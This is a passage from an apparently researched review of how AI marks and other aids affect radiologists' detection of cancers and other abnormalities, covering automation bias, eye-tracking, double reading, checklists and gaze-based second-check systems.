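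The test set was also very unlike ordinary screening. Two-thirds of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in a screening programme, and the AI was wrong about 28 of the 60 mammograms. If the false-negative cases had no marks, 14 of the 20 unmarked mammograms contained a cancer.

In a clinic, a lack of marks is much better evidence that a woman is healthy than it is in the experiment. Suppose that five in every 1,000 women have cancer, and that the AI marks 90% of the cancers and 10% of the healthy mammograms. Only about one unmarked mammogram in 1,800 would contain a cancer. A reader who is less willing to act on a faint shadow because the AI left it unmarked would usually be right, so some of what looks like bias in the experiment may be a sensible habit in practice. The drop to 39% shows how much that habit can harm a reader's performance when the AI is wrong.

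The effect could be larger or smaller in a clinic. Readers there would see the AI make far fewer mistakes, which should increase their trust in it. But the readers in this study had little experience with AI, and readers who use it every day may learn which kinds of cancer it tends to miss.

### Did the readers miss cancers because they looked less?

*What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, an AuntMinnieEurope commentary on the study, attributes the missed cancers to reduced looking. Readers did look slightly less on the false-negative AI cases, making 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it (p = .03).

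That is a drop of only 6%, while the share of cancers missed roughly doubled, from 29% to 61%. To see how much a 6% drop might matter, suppose that every fixation gives the reader the same independent chance of finding the cancer and that reading time stays the same. The miss rate with AI would then be

0.29^(0.44 / 0.47) ≈ 0.31.

So we would expect the readers to have missed about 31% of the cancers, not 61%. Under the same assumptions, they would have had to make about 60% fewer fixations to miss 61%.

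The calculation does not rule out that the readers made nearly as many fixations but on other parts of the breast, particularly if the AI had marked a harmless spot elsewhere in the same image. Dwell time on the cancers would be a better test.

These fixation rates are also far below the usual rate of about four per second, so the measure must have left out most fixations. It may have counted only long fixations, or only those in certain parts of the image.

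Accounts of the study differ on which cases had shorter fixations. AuntMinnie reports that the average fixation fell from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds on the cancers that the AI missed. The abstract by Taib and colleagues gives the same fall for healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the full paper, which describes a quicker and more superficial review of false-positive marks. AuntMinnie's version is therefore probably a mistake. Either way, a fall of 0.02 seconds is too small to explain why readers missed so many more cancers.

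Another possibility is that readers looked at the cancers and decided not to report them. A reader who is unsure about a shadow may dismiss it because the AI did not mark it. This would be a decision error, and it could happen without any change in gaze.

### Harmless spots that the AI marked

On the 14 healthy mammograms with false marks, readers' median specificity, the share of healthy cases they called healthy, rose from 21% to 39%. It should have fallen if they simply reported whatever the AI marked. AuntMinnie quotes Taib and colleagues as suggesting that readers may dismiss false-positive suggestions. Hall similarly concludes that readers' scepticism towards marks was fairly well judged.

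But the marks came with scores, and a low score may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie shows a healthy mammogram on which the AI marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the 10 readers marked something on it as suspicious without AI, but only two did with AI. If the low scores reassured them, readers were following the AI when they raised fewer false alarms, just as they may have been when they missed more cancers.

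A general reluctance to report cancer in the second round could also explain both results. The typical reader called 11 of these 14 healthy mammograms abnormal without AI and eight or nine with it, so reports of cancer became less common whether or not cancer was present. General reluctance should also have made readers miss more of the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly, while trust in the AI should have helped them find more.

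*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, another reader study with an unusually high share of cancers, found a similar pattern. With AI support, sensitivity fell by 7%, specificity rose by 28%, and radiologists took 38% less time.

False marks were more misleading in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in artery walls. Inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had wrongly marked something. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. With so few people in each group, one or two suggestible readers could account for much of the difference.

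*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave less protection. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing a category that they believed an AI had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% and 46% correctly. Each gap combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so it is larger than the harm measured against reading without AI.

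### Seeing the AI's marks afterwards

Having readers form their own opinion first might limit automation bias. In a laboratory experiment in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people who searched a mammogram before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the marks from the start, without raising more false alarms. However, they missed 11% of the cancers that the computer had marked correctly, compared with 6% for the other group. Perhaps some were reluctant to change an answer they had already given.

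In a less encouraging study, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers secretly altered 30% of the AI's advice to make it plausible but wrong. When radiologists saw the altered advice before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they decided first and saw it afterwards, they changed a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180 (34%). Deciding first may keep readers from overlooking a cancer in their initial search, but it helps little if they then drop a correct answer to follow the AI.

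Warnings also have limited effects. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that a mild warning about the computer's errors hardly changed how people searched. Telling people outright not to use its marks reduced misses and false alarms when the marks were wrong. When cancers were rarer, the same instruction reduced false alarms but not misses. In all three experiments, people still did worse when the marks were wrong.

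### Where readers look when the AI is usually right

In 2012, Trafton Drew and colleagues studied how computer marks affect gaze in volunteers searching for simple targets against a noisy background. Volunteers who had the marks looked at less of the display. When the marks showed where a target might be, these volunteers also missed more unmarked targets than people who searched without marks.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Jessie Gommers and colleagues had twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, with and without AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk category, and readers could press a button to see its marks.

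Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, reports that with AI, the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, but they spent 5.4 seconds looking at the cancers instead of 4.4. Their accuracy, measured by the area under the curve (the probability that a reader will rate a random mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy one), rose by about 4%. Sensitivity rose from 82% to 87% and specificity from 89% to 91%, although neither change was statistically significant. The radiologists took about 30 seconds per mammogram with or without AI.

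So the radiologists looked at about 14% less of the breast and did better overall, which is another reason to doubt that a 6% drop in fixations explains the missed cancers in the study by Taib and colleagues. But an average over 150 mammograms could hide worse performance on the few cancers that the AI missed, because extra time on correctly marked cancers would offset it.

In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers acknowledges that relying too heavily on wrong AI suggestions could lead to missed cancers. She considers the risk of wrong suggestions relatively low because AI can read mammograms about as well as radiologists can. But a low error rate doesn't show how much each error affects readers' performance, and it may make readers less prepared for the errors that remain.

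In an editorial that Hall quotes, Jeremy Wolfe asks how rare cancer would seem to readers who use AI in practice. If 0.4% of women have cancer and AI safely removes half of the mammograms, still only 0.8% of the remaining women have cancer. The prevalence effect should therefore remain strong, and a test in which half of the women have cancer cannot measure it.

Marks do not always make readers look at less of an image. The chest X-ray study by Matsumoto and colleagues used boxes that the researchers had prepared to imitate an AI. When a box correctly marked a nodule or mass, the three radiologists looked at it 1.3 seconds sooner, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. They also spent about five seconds longer on each X-ray. All three read with the boxes in their first session and without them in the second, so they may have hurried the second time.

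The three radiologists reacted very differently when the boxes were wrong. The table gives their results for 12 X-rays with a nodule or mass but no box, and for 12 normal X-rays with a false box.

| Radiologist's experience | Unmarked lesions found, without boxes | Unmarked lesions found, with boxes | Healthy X-rays called healthy, without boxes | Healthy X-rays called healthy, with a false box |
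|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 years | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| 5 years | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| 1 year | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The radiologist with five years' experience accepted almost everything the boxes suggested and was by far the fastest. The other two found slightly more of the unmarked lesions with boxes than without. Together, the three found 17 of 36 with boxes and 20 of 36 without, and the drop came entirely from the first radiologist. A hospital that measured only its radiologists' average performance would not know that one of them had almost stopped reading independently. In the study by Taib and colleagues, by contrast, all 10 readers seem to have got worse.

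*The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, by Belde, Kapaj and colleagues, examines the order in which readers search an image. Six trainee radiologists and six experts in chest imaging read 50 X-rays before, with and after AI. The researchers divided each image into a grid of 49 squares and recorded the sequence of squares each reader looked at. They measured the difference between two sequences by counting how many squares they would have to add, remove or replace to turn one into the other, then dividing by the length of the sequence. For example, turning A-B-C-D into A-C-D-E takes two changes, removing B and adding E, so the difference is two divided by four, or one half.

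The trainees' gaze sequences became less consistent when they used AI and stayed that way afterwards, while the experts' sequences hardly changed. A trainee who follows no regular route may forget to check part of the lung. But jumping straight to an AI mark also makes a sequence less regular, and it may be a good way to find a nodule. Belde and colleagues' results concern gaze, not missed disease, so it is too early to conclude that AI makes trainees worse at finding abnormalities.

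### How AI can help overall and still cause misses

The best evidence that AI improves screening comes from a Swedish trial described in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious findings and sorted mammograms by risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read each one.

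Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening (p = .031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

A cancer counted as missed if doctors diagnosed it between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 82 of these "interval cancers" in the AI group and 93 in the ordinary group. These numbers and the two sensitivities imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers.

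This affects how to read the rise in sensitivity. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been

338 / (338 + 93) ≈ 78%.

So most of the improvement came from finding additional cancers at screening, many of which would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding these early may well benefit the women, but it differs from catching cancers that would otherwise soon have caused symptoms. The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the ordinary group, and the true ratio could plausibly lie between 0.65 and 1.18, so a large overall increase in missed cancers is unlikely.

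The trial tested the whole arrangement, including the sorting and the change in the number of readers, so it cannot isolate the effect of the marks. The table shows how its result can be consistent with the finding that readers do worse on cancers that the AI misses. All the numbers in the table are invented for illustration, but the totals are close to the sensitivities in the trial.

| Type of cancer | Number | Found without AI | Found with AI |
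|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the AI | 900 | 675 (75%) | 765 (85%) |
| Not marked by the AI | 100 | 65 (65%) | 35 (35%) |
| All | 1,000 | 740 (74%) | 800 (80%) |

Readers in this example find 90 more of the marked cancers and 30 fewer of the unmarked ones, a net gain of 60. A trial that reported only the totals would correctly show a clear benefit, but it would not show the 30 misses that the AI caused. If readers could use the marks without becoming worse at finding unmarked cancers, the total would rise to 830.

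The balance depends on how many cancers the AI marks. If s is the share it marks, g is the gain on marked cancers and l is the loss on unmarked ones, the overall change in sensitivity is

s × g − (1 − s) × l.

If readers' sensitivity rises by 10 percentage points for cancers the AI marks and falls by 30 for those it misses, AI improves overall sensitivity only when it marks more than 75% of the cancers. In the test set used by Taib and colleagues, it marked 26 of 40, or 65%. Under the same assumptions, overall sensitivity on that set would fall by four points, compared with a gain of six in the example above. A test set with many AI mistakes is useful for measuring the harm from each mistake, but a poor guide to whether a screening programme should use AI.

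The share of cancers that an AI marks can also change. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the breast radiologist Paola Clauser warns that readers used to an AI performing well may not notice when an update to the software or the mammography machine makes the AI worse. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that resembles its own patients.

### Abnormalities that the AI was not built to find

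The Swedish trial counted breast cancers, so it could not show whether marks make readers overlook something else. The most striking evidence that they might comes from surgery and did not involve AI. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment with a stray screw and a misplaced optic nerve, which Hults and colleagues describe, some of the surgeons used a display with outlines of important structures drawn over the camera's view. They steered the camera more accurately, but only one of the 15 noticed the screw or the nerve, compared with 12 of the 17 who used an ordinary display.

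A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the counts came from asking the surgeons directly about each object. When Dixon and colleagues asked only whether anything had seemed unusual, just four of the 32 surgeons mentioned something.

Later studies suggest that drawing guidance over the image makes unexpected objects easier to miss, but that guidance on a separate screen can do so too. Dixon's group compared an overlay with the same guidance on a second monitor. Eight of 25 surgeons noticed the screw with the overlay, compared with 15 of 25 with the second monitor. In a study by Marcus and colleagues, medical students and junior doctors searched a model head for an aneurysm. Nine of 10 noticed a surgical clip without guidance, four of 10 with guidance on a separate screen, and two, four and four of 10 with three kinds of overlay.

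In the experiment where surgeons watched a film of an operation, an overlay made no clear difference, and about a quarter noticed the swab with or without one. The researchers suggest that the overlays in the earlier experiments caused misses because handling the tracking equipment made the surgeons' task harder. If so, marks that make a radiologist's work easier might not have the same effect.

Radiology has more direct tests, but they are old. Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007), in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, had 16 readers examine each of 57 chest X-rays twice, once as it was and once with an artificial lung nodule added. About half of the X-rays also showed some other abnormality. A simulated computer mark always pointed to the nodule and never to anything else.

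Adding the nodule and its mark slightly reduced the readers' accuracy for the other abnormalities, from an area under the curve of 0.68 to 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. An earlier experiment had found a similar loss when the nodule had no mark (p = .52 for the difference between the two losses), so the nodule itself may have been responsible, through satisfaction of search.

Readers given marks may also have needed more evidence before reporting the other abnormalities (p = .052). Berbaum and colleagues think this may mean that these readers searched less for those abnormalities. The comparison is weak because the marked and unmarked nodules came from separate experiments.

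In *Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest*, Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues (2013) had 15 trainee radiologists read 51 chest CT scans, 24 of which contained faint nodules. Simulated marks made the trainees much more accurate at finding nodules without making them less accurate at finding other abnormalities. Perhaps finding nodules took less effort with the marks, leaving more for the rest of the scan.

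There seems to be no similar test from 2025 or 2026 with a modern AI system. The older results are mildly reassuring, but readers in both experiments had to look for several kinds of disease. A radiologist who opens a lung screening scan mainly to check an AI's nodule marks may behave more like the radiologists who searched only for nodules and missed the breast mass. Researchers could test this directly with Williams and colleagues' scan by giving correct nodule marks to a random half of the radiologists and telling all of them to report anything abnormal. If those given marks noticed the mass less often, that would show that the AI had narrowed their search.

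*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists’ Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how that narrowing could happen. Six trainee radiologists and two medical students reported on 35 chest X-rays in three ways, in sessions at least two weeks apart. They first typed a free-text report, then filled in a template covering a few common findings, and finally checked the same template after an AI had filled it in.

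With both versions of the template, readers tended to look less at the tops of the lungs and at structures outside the lungs and heart. The template had no place to record a collapsed lung or a problem with the bones or soft tissue. None of the gaze measures differed significantly between the template with the AI's entries and the empty one, so the list of questions probably narrowed the readers' search more than the AI did. Khoobi and colleagues did not test whether readers also missed more abnormalities in the areas they looked at less.

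### Checking a report that someone else has drafted

Khoobi and colleagues also studied how readers correct an AI's work. They compared every report with the majority opinion of six expert radiologists, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Readers scored 0.58 with free-text reports, 0.60 with the empty template and 0.71 when they checked the AI's entries. The average time per X-ray fell from 88 seconds to 37 and then to 25.

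The AI alone scored 0.81, so the readers must have replaced many correct entries with wrong ones, the opposite of automation bias. The researchers had told them that the AI was a work in progress and could make mistakes, and six of the eight said they had little trust in it. The AI had been trained on X-rays from the same hospital, so it might do less well elsewhere. Because the three sessions always came in the same order, practice could explain some of the improvement, although the readers were hardly more accurate in the second session than in the first.

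The four less experienced readers improved most, from 0.54 with free reports to 0.71 with the AI's entries. But the time they spent looking at each X-ray fell from 28 seconds to nine. They spent about 17 seconds with the empty template, so the AI was not the only reason for the drop. A shorter look may do little harm when the AI is accurate, but nine seconds might not be enough to find something important that the AI's entries left out.

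A template is easier to check than a page of prose, where a mistake can sit between correct sentences. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) tested how well doctors notice such mistakes in reports that involved no AI. They gave 90 doctors, mostly in general medicine and emergency medicine, four written radiology reports and 12 minutes to describe the abnormalities and recommend next steps. One report contained a sentence that did not belong. For half of the doctors, it said that the patient's pupils reacted normally to light, an eye examination finding that a scan cannot show. For the others, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who* warning the reader not to blink.

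Of the 44 doctors given the line from *Doctor Who*, 33 (75%) noticed it, but only 10 of the 46 given the line about pupils (22%) did. Senior doctors noticed their line more often than trainees (61% versus 43%), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .13).

The true noticing rates may be higher because Kates and colleagues never asked directly about the inserted sentence. This is a particular problem for the line about pupils, because the doctors' task was to list abnormalities and the line described normal pupils. A doctor could have noticed it, taken it for a harmless copying error and moved on. Only one participant wrote that they would contact the radiology department about the inserted text.

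Still, the contrast suggests that a mistake is harder to catch when it sounds like the rest of the report. This is a concern for AI-written drafts, whose mistakes are likely to be worded in ordinary medical language. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident text from generative AI worsens automation bias, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

The doctors in Kates and colleagues' experiment also had an advantage because the mistake was on the page. When a draft leaves out a tumour, there is no wrong sentence to notice. As with the X-ray that had no collarbone, the reader can notice the omission only by searching the image as if the draft did not exist.

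## Tests of ways to catch what a reader overlooks

The obvious way to catch an overlooked abnormality is to search the image again, but how well this works depends on why the reader missed it. A reader who missed a nodule by chance will probably find it on a second look, but will probably miss it again if the cause was that the nodule is very faint or that they habitually skip that part of the lung.

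### Would the same person miss it twice?

To measure how much of a miss is luck, Li and colleagues showed people every search display twice, mixed in among hundreds of others. Call the share of targets that a person misses on the first appearance P1, the share they miss on the second P2, and the share they miss both times P12. If misses are random, missing a target once has no bearing on whether the person will miss it again, so

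P12 = P1 × P2.

If something fixed about the display causes the misses, the person overlooks the same targets each time. P12 is then as large as it can be, which is the smaller of the two miss rates:

P12 = min(P1, P2).

When people missed clear white letters on a plain background, they did so almost entirely at random. Li and colleagues then put letters of varying contrast on a mottled background that resembled a mammogram. People still missed the clearer letters mostly at random, but they often missed the same faint ones twice.

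Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, 2024) kept all the letters clear and made the search harder by crowding some together. The 34 people in the analysis missed 22% of isolated targets and 31% of targets in a cluster. On a scale from 0, the value predicted if errors are random, to 1, the value predicted if they are fixed, joint misses averaged 0.20 for isolated targets and 0.30 for clustered ones.

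Suppose a person misses 22% of targets each time they look. If the misses are random, two looks leave 0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 5% of targets unfound. If they are fixed, the second look achieves nothing and 22% remain. At the estimated mix, the share left is

0.048 + 0.20 × (0.22 − 0.048) ≈ 8%.

For clustered targets, the same calculation gives 10% if misses are random, 31% if they are fixed and 16% at the estimated mix.

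The 0.20 could mean that a fifth of misses are certain to recur, or that some targets are merely harder to find than others. For example, if half the targets had a 4% chance of being missed on each look and the other half had a 40% chance, two looks would also leave about 8% unfound. Showing each display three times could help distinguish these possibilities. After three looks, about 6% of targets would remain unfound if some are unfindable for that person, compared with 3% if some are merely harder.

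These were letter searches by people with no medical training, and half of the displays contained a target. The same person also looked both times. Two different people might do better if they habitually skip different things. Wolfe and colleagues found no display that nearly everyone missed, but their data could rule out only the largest effects of this kind.

### Two radiologists reading the same images

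*Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) summarises 46 studies of double reading, in which a second radiologist examines the same images. It excludes studies that dealt only with mammography or other screening. Some of the 46 studies give the share of abnormalities found by one reader and by two, so the calculation can be repeated for radiologists.

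| What the radiologists looked for | One reader missed | Two would miss if misses were random | Two actually missed | Position from random (0) to fixed (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer on chest X-rays | 67% | 45% | 54% | 0.41 |
| Lung nodules on CT | 50% | 25% | 37% | 0.48 |
| Lung nodules on low-dose CT | 36% | 13% | 21% | 0.35 |
| Abnormalities on breast MRI | 20% | 4% | 9% | 0.31 |

The last column is a rough estimate because it assumes the two readers were equally good. If one was better, their misses overlapped even more than the column shows. Radiologists' misses therefore seem to be less random than those in the letter searches, probably because some nodules, like the faint letters, are hard for everyone. But a second reader still found between a fifth and a little over half of what the first missed.

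The readers need to work separately. In the study of lung cancer on X-rays, two radiologists who read independently found 46% of the cancers, while two who read together and agreed on an answer found 37%, hardly more than the 33% that one radiologist found alone. In a study of 994 barium enemas (X-rays of the bowel), reading together did not increase sensitivity, and the share of healthy patients called abnormal rose from 9% to 14%.

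Independent reading also increases false alarms if a case counts as abnormal whenever either reader reports something. False alarms rose from 8% to 13% for the chest X-rays and from 12% to 19% for breast MRI. Among 186 patients who had a CT scan of the colon, adding a second reader raised the number of cancers found from 11 to 12 and the number of false alarms from 5 to 10.

In a 1978 study of 100 chest X-rays, using a third independent reading to settle disagreements between the first two cut errors by 37% but raised the cost of each error-free reading by 19%.

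The main drawback of double reading is that it roughly doubles the time radiologists spend. How much it helps depends on the kind of scan. When two radiologists read 3,763 ordinary X-rays, they disagreed significantly on about one in 33. When specialists reread 1,081 emergency head CTs, they found four clinically significant errors, or about one in 270. But when radiologists reread the CTs of 105 patients with multiple injuries, they found 31 major injuries that the first reader had not recognized, about one for every three or four patients. Geijer and Geijer therefore suggest reserving systematic double reading for high-risk examinations.

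Maskell writes in *The practice of radiology needs to change* that the only clear solution for now is independent review by another person, or perhaps by the same person on another occasion. He adds that staff shortages have severely limited such review.

### Why a second reader may need a different question

All of these studies concern abnormalities that the readers were looking for. Double reading may be less effective against inattentional blindness, because two readers with the same narrow task share an attentional set.

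The breast-mass experiment, in which 33 of 50 radiologists missed the mass, gives some idea of the problem. If a hospital had picked any two of them as its first and second readers, the chance that both missed it would have been

(33 × 32) / (50 × 49) ≈ 43%.

For the gorilla, which 20 of 24 radiologists missed, the same calculation gives a 69% chance that both readers miss it. The second reader helps, but far less than in the letter search, because a task that makes one reader miss the mass tends to make the other miss it too.

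Suppose instead that the second reader has a different question. Only 3% of radiologists missed the mass when they had a list of possible findings to check. Pairing one of them with a radiologist searching for nodules would leave about 0.66 × 0.03 ≈ 2% of such masses unfound. This estimate is too optimistic for a hospital because the list named the breast mass, but a less specific question could leave many more than 2% unfound and still improve on 43%.

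The closest evidence to a clinical test is the MRI audit in which routine readers missed small stroke lesions in 21 patients. Two other readers were asked to look for such lesions. The first missed them in one patient and the second in eight. Even if all of those patients were among the 21, adding the first reader would have caught the lesions in 20 of the 21, and adding the second would have caught them in 13. How many false alarms either reader would have added is unknown.

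Cancer follow-up might be a good place to try this. Radiologists often measure the same few tumours on successive scans to see whether treatment is working. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* gives the example of a radiologist who measured four tumours with tracking software and overlooked other lesions, and attributes the oversight to inattentional blindness. A second radiologist who repeated the measurements could easily make the same mistake, but one asked only whether anything new had appeared would have a reason to look elsewhere.

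No trial seems to have randomly assigned second readers to the same question or a different one. A cheaper option is for one radiologist to start without knowing the question. *Errors in Radiology* recommends looking at the images before reading the patient's history, so that the history does not have too much influence. This might widen the first search, but the advice is untested, and the radiologist would still need to look again after learning what the doctor wanted to find out.

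### Checklists and structured reports

With a checklist, readers work through the additional questions themselves. This should help most when they would otherwise forget to examine a region or stop after finding one abnormality. In *Satisfaction of search*, an experiment that imitated medical image reading, people who missed a second target tended to have stopped searching early. A reminder to continue might prevent some of those misses. It is less likely to help a reader who looks at an abnormality without recognising it.

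The trials are not encouraging. The checklist in Guangzhou did not detectably change how often radiologists missed the breast mass. But the groups had only 18 and 14 people, so the checklist could have raised or lowered the miss rate by nearly 30 percentage points.

In a 1999 study that Geijer and Geijer summarise, four radiologists read the CT scans of 147 ovarian cancer cases with and without a checklist. Their sensitivity was about 93% either way, and their specificity was 79% without the checklist and 80% with it. They already found nearly everything without the checklist, so it could add little. Combining separate readings left sensitivity about the same but raised specificity to 85%. Using several readings therefore need not increase false alarms, if the rule for combining them is stricter than accepting any finding that either reader reports.

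Structured reports build the checklist into the form the radiologist fills in. *Structured reporting in radiology*, a review of 63 studies, found the studies too varied to combine. One study reported that a template reduced the number of features missing from CT reports on pancreatic cancer. But a more complete report does not always mean that the radiologist saw more, because a radiologist writing without a template may check an artery, find it normal and not mention it.

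*Structured Reporting in Neuroradiology*, a pilot study of patients with newly found brain tumours, showed that structured reports covered both the tumours and other findings more thoroughly than free-text reports. Even so, the expert who filled in the template missed a tumour on the nerve for hearing and balance, an aneurysm and a small stroke, although the template included prompts for tumours, blood vessels and the signal that reveals a recent stroke. Each report took almost eight minutes on average.

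An Australian audit found no sign that templates prevented misses in ordinary work. Gormly, Brown and Agarwal (2024), in *Errors in oncology CT*, examined 134 cancer CT reports in a database of discrepancies, 96% of which involved a failure to detect something. Two-thirds of the missed lesions were at a typical site of spread for that cancer, where a template should be most useful. Radiologists had used a template for 92 of the reports (69%), and the audit found no significant link between template use and error rates. But a database of errors is weak evidence on this question because it doesn't show how often radiologists use templates overall. If they used templates for 90% of all cancer scans, 69% among the errors would suggest that templates help, but if they used them for half, it would suggest the reverse.

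Templates also have drawbacks besides the time they take to fill in. Francis (2019), in *Structured reporting*, warns that looking away from the images to complete a template may cause misses, and that stock phrases can end up in the wrong report, such as "no gallstones" for a patient whose gallbladder has been removed. A template may also prevent some misses but cause others, since the readers in Khoobi and colleagues' study tended to look less at areas their template did not cover.

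### Guiding the eyes around the image

If readers miss things because they never look at them, leading their eyes around the image might help. Li and colleagues tried three ways to do this in the letter search, with about 20 people for each. In one version, a yellow dot jumped to a random place every half second. In another, participants were told to follow a large square as it moved along a spiral path. Neither of these versions reduced misses.

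The spiral is a simple test of systematic search, and its failure is a reason not to assume that viewing an image in a fixed order will reveal more. But following a moving square for an hour is very different from practising a search routine for years. Radiologists also know what to look for at each stop in their routine, which the square did not show.

The third version drew a yellow box around every letter, without indicating which one was the target. This reduced misses, mainly those that would have recurred, but people took longer to search. In a 2025 follow-up with an eye tracker, Li and colleagues found that the boxes helped only with the faintest targets. They mostly drew people's eyes to places they would have skipped, so they prevented search errors more than recognition errors. This time the boxes did not significantly slow the search.

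A radiologist could get similar help from software that marks every spot that might be a nodule. On a chest CT, the software could mark a great many vessels, and checking them all would take time and lead to false alarms. Its designers would also need to define what counts as a candidate. Boxes around small white spots in the lungs would not reveal a breast mass and might make it easier to overlook.

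### Showing readers where they have looked

Kundel's group tried using an eye tracker to show each reader of a chest X-ray where their own gaze had lingered, so that they could examine those places again.

In the X-ray study where readers had looked for more than a second at 65% of the nodules they missed, marking every place they looked at for that long would have given them another chance at those nodules, but not at the other 35%. It would also have sent them back to places they had already examined and dismissed, and some readers would presumably have dismissed them again.

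Showing readers the places they had not looked at would address search errors instead. This could be very slow on CT, because the radiologists in the study by Rubin's team would have had to go back and search nearly three-quarters of the lung.

*Collaborative Integration of AI and Human Expertise* (Awasthi, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes CoRaX, a system designed to be more selective. After a radiologist has read a chest X-ray, CoRaX receives the image, the report and a recording of the radiologist's gaze. An AI classifier lists the abnormalities it detects in the image, and CoRaX compares this list with the report. If the report omits one of them, CoRaX uses the gaze recording to estimate where it is on the image. The radiologist then sees the name of the suspected abnormality and a highlighted region, and decides whether to change the report.

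The classifier flags a suspected miss, and the gaze recording mainly helps to locate it. In *Enhancing Radiological Diagnosis*, an earlier version of the paper, Awasthi, Le and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the share of errors corrected depends largely on the classifier. If a radiologist never looked at the abnormality, the recording would also contain no useful gaze data for locating it, so the researchers aim CoRaX at recognition and decision errors.

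The researchers tested CoRaX on existing recordings for 271 X-rays whose reports contained 332 abnormalities of five common types, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around a lung. To imitate misses, they deleted or negated some of these abnormalities in the reports. In one test, they altered 93 chosen at random, and CoRaX identified 71 (76%) with 9 false alarms. In the other, they altered 146 that the original reports had described as uncertain, and CoRaX identified 115 (79%) with 10 false alarms.

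No radiologist used CoRaX in either test, and Awasthi and colleagues describe testing with radiologists in real conditions as a future goal. They counted a suggestion as "accepted" if it matched the original report. In the first test, almost 86% of all interactions scored above zero, including many in which CoRaX correctly suggested nothing. RSNA's *Collaborative AI Targets Perceptual Misses in Chest Radiography* wrongly reports this figure as the share of suggestions that radiologists accepted.

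The simulated misses also differ from real ones. The radiologists had seen and reported every one of these abnormalities, so the gaze data came from people who had noticed them. Someone who overlooks an abnormality may look at it only briefly or not at all. Real misses are also likely to be fainter on average, which would make them harder for the classifier too. Of the abnormalities that the researchers randomly removed from the reports, CoRaX found all 10 enlarged hearts but only 14 of 23 areas of collapsed lung.

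False alarms would make up a larger share of CoRaX's suggestions in practice than in testing, because real misses are less common. If radiologists made a correctable mistake on 4% of X-rays and CoRaX performed as it did in the first test, it would correctly point out about 30 misses and raise about 33 false alarms for every 1,000 X-rays. More than half of its suggestions would be wrong. *Beyond the First Read* (2025) describes a similar second check that doesn't use gaze data. It found 78% of simulated misses, but only 44% of its suggestions were correct.

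Neither system would help much with strict inattentional blindness unless its classifier covered the unexpected object. A check for five common chest conditions will not find a retained guidewire. It may still catch ordinary misses, and if the eye tracker works reliably, most of the extra time will go to reviewing the suggestions.

A trial with live readers would need to separate the system's contribution from the benefit of looking again. Researchers could ask radiologists to report on new X-rays while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, then randomly divide the cases into three groups. The radiologists would see CoRaX's suggestions for the first group, see the same suggestions without the highlighted region for the second, and only take a second look of the same length for the third. If the suggestions worked no better than the second look, the hospital would not need to buy the eye tracker.
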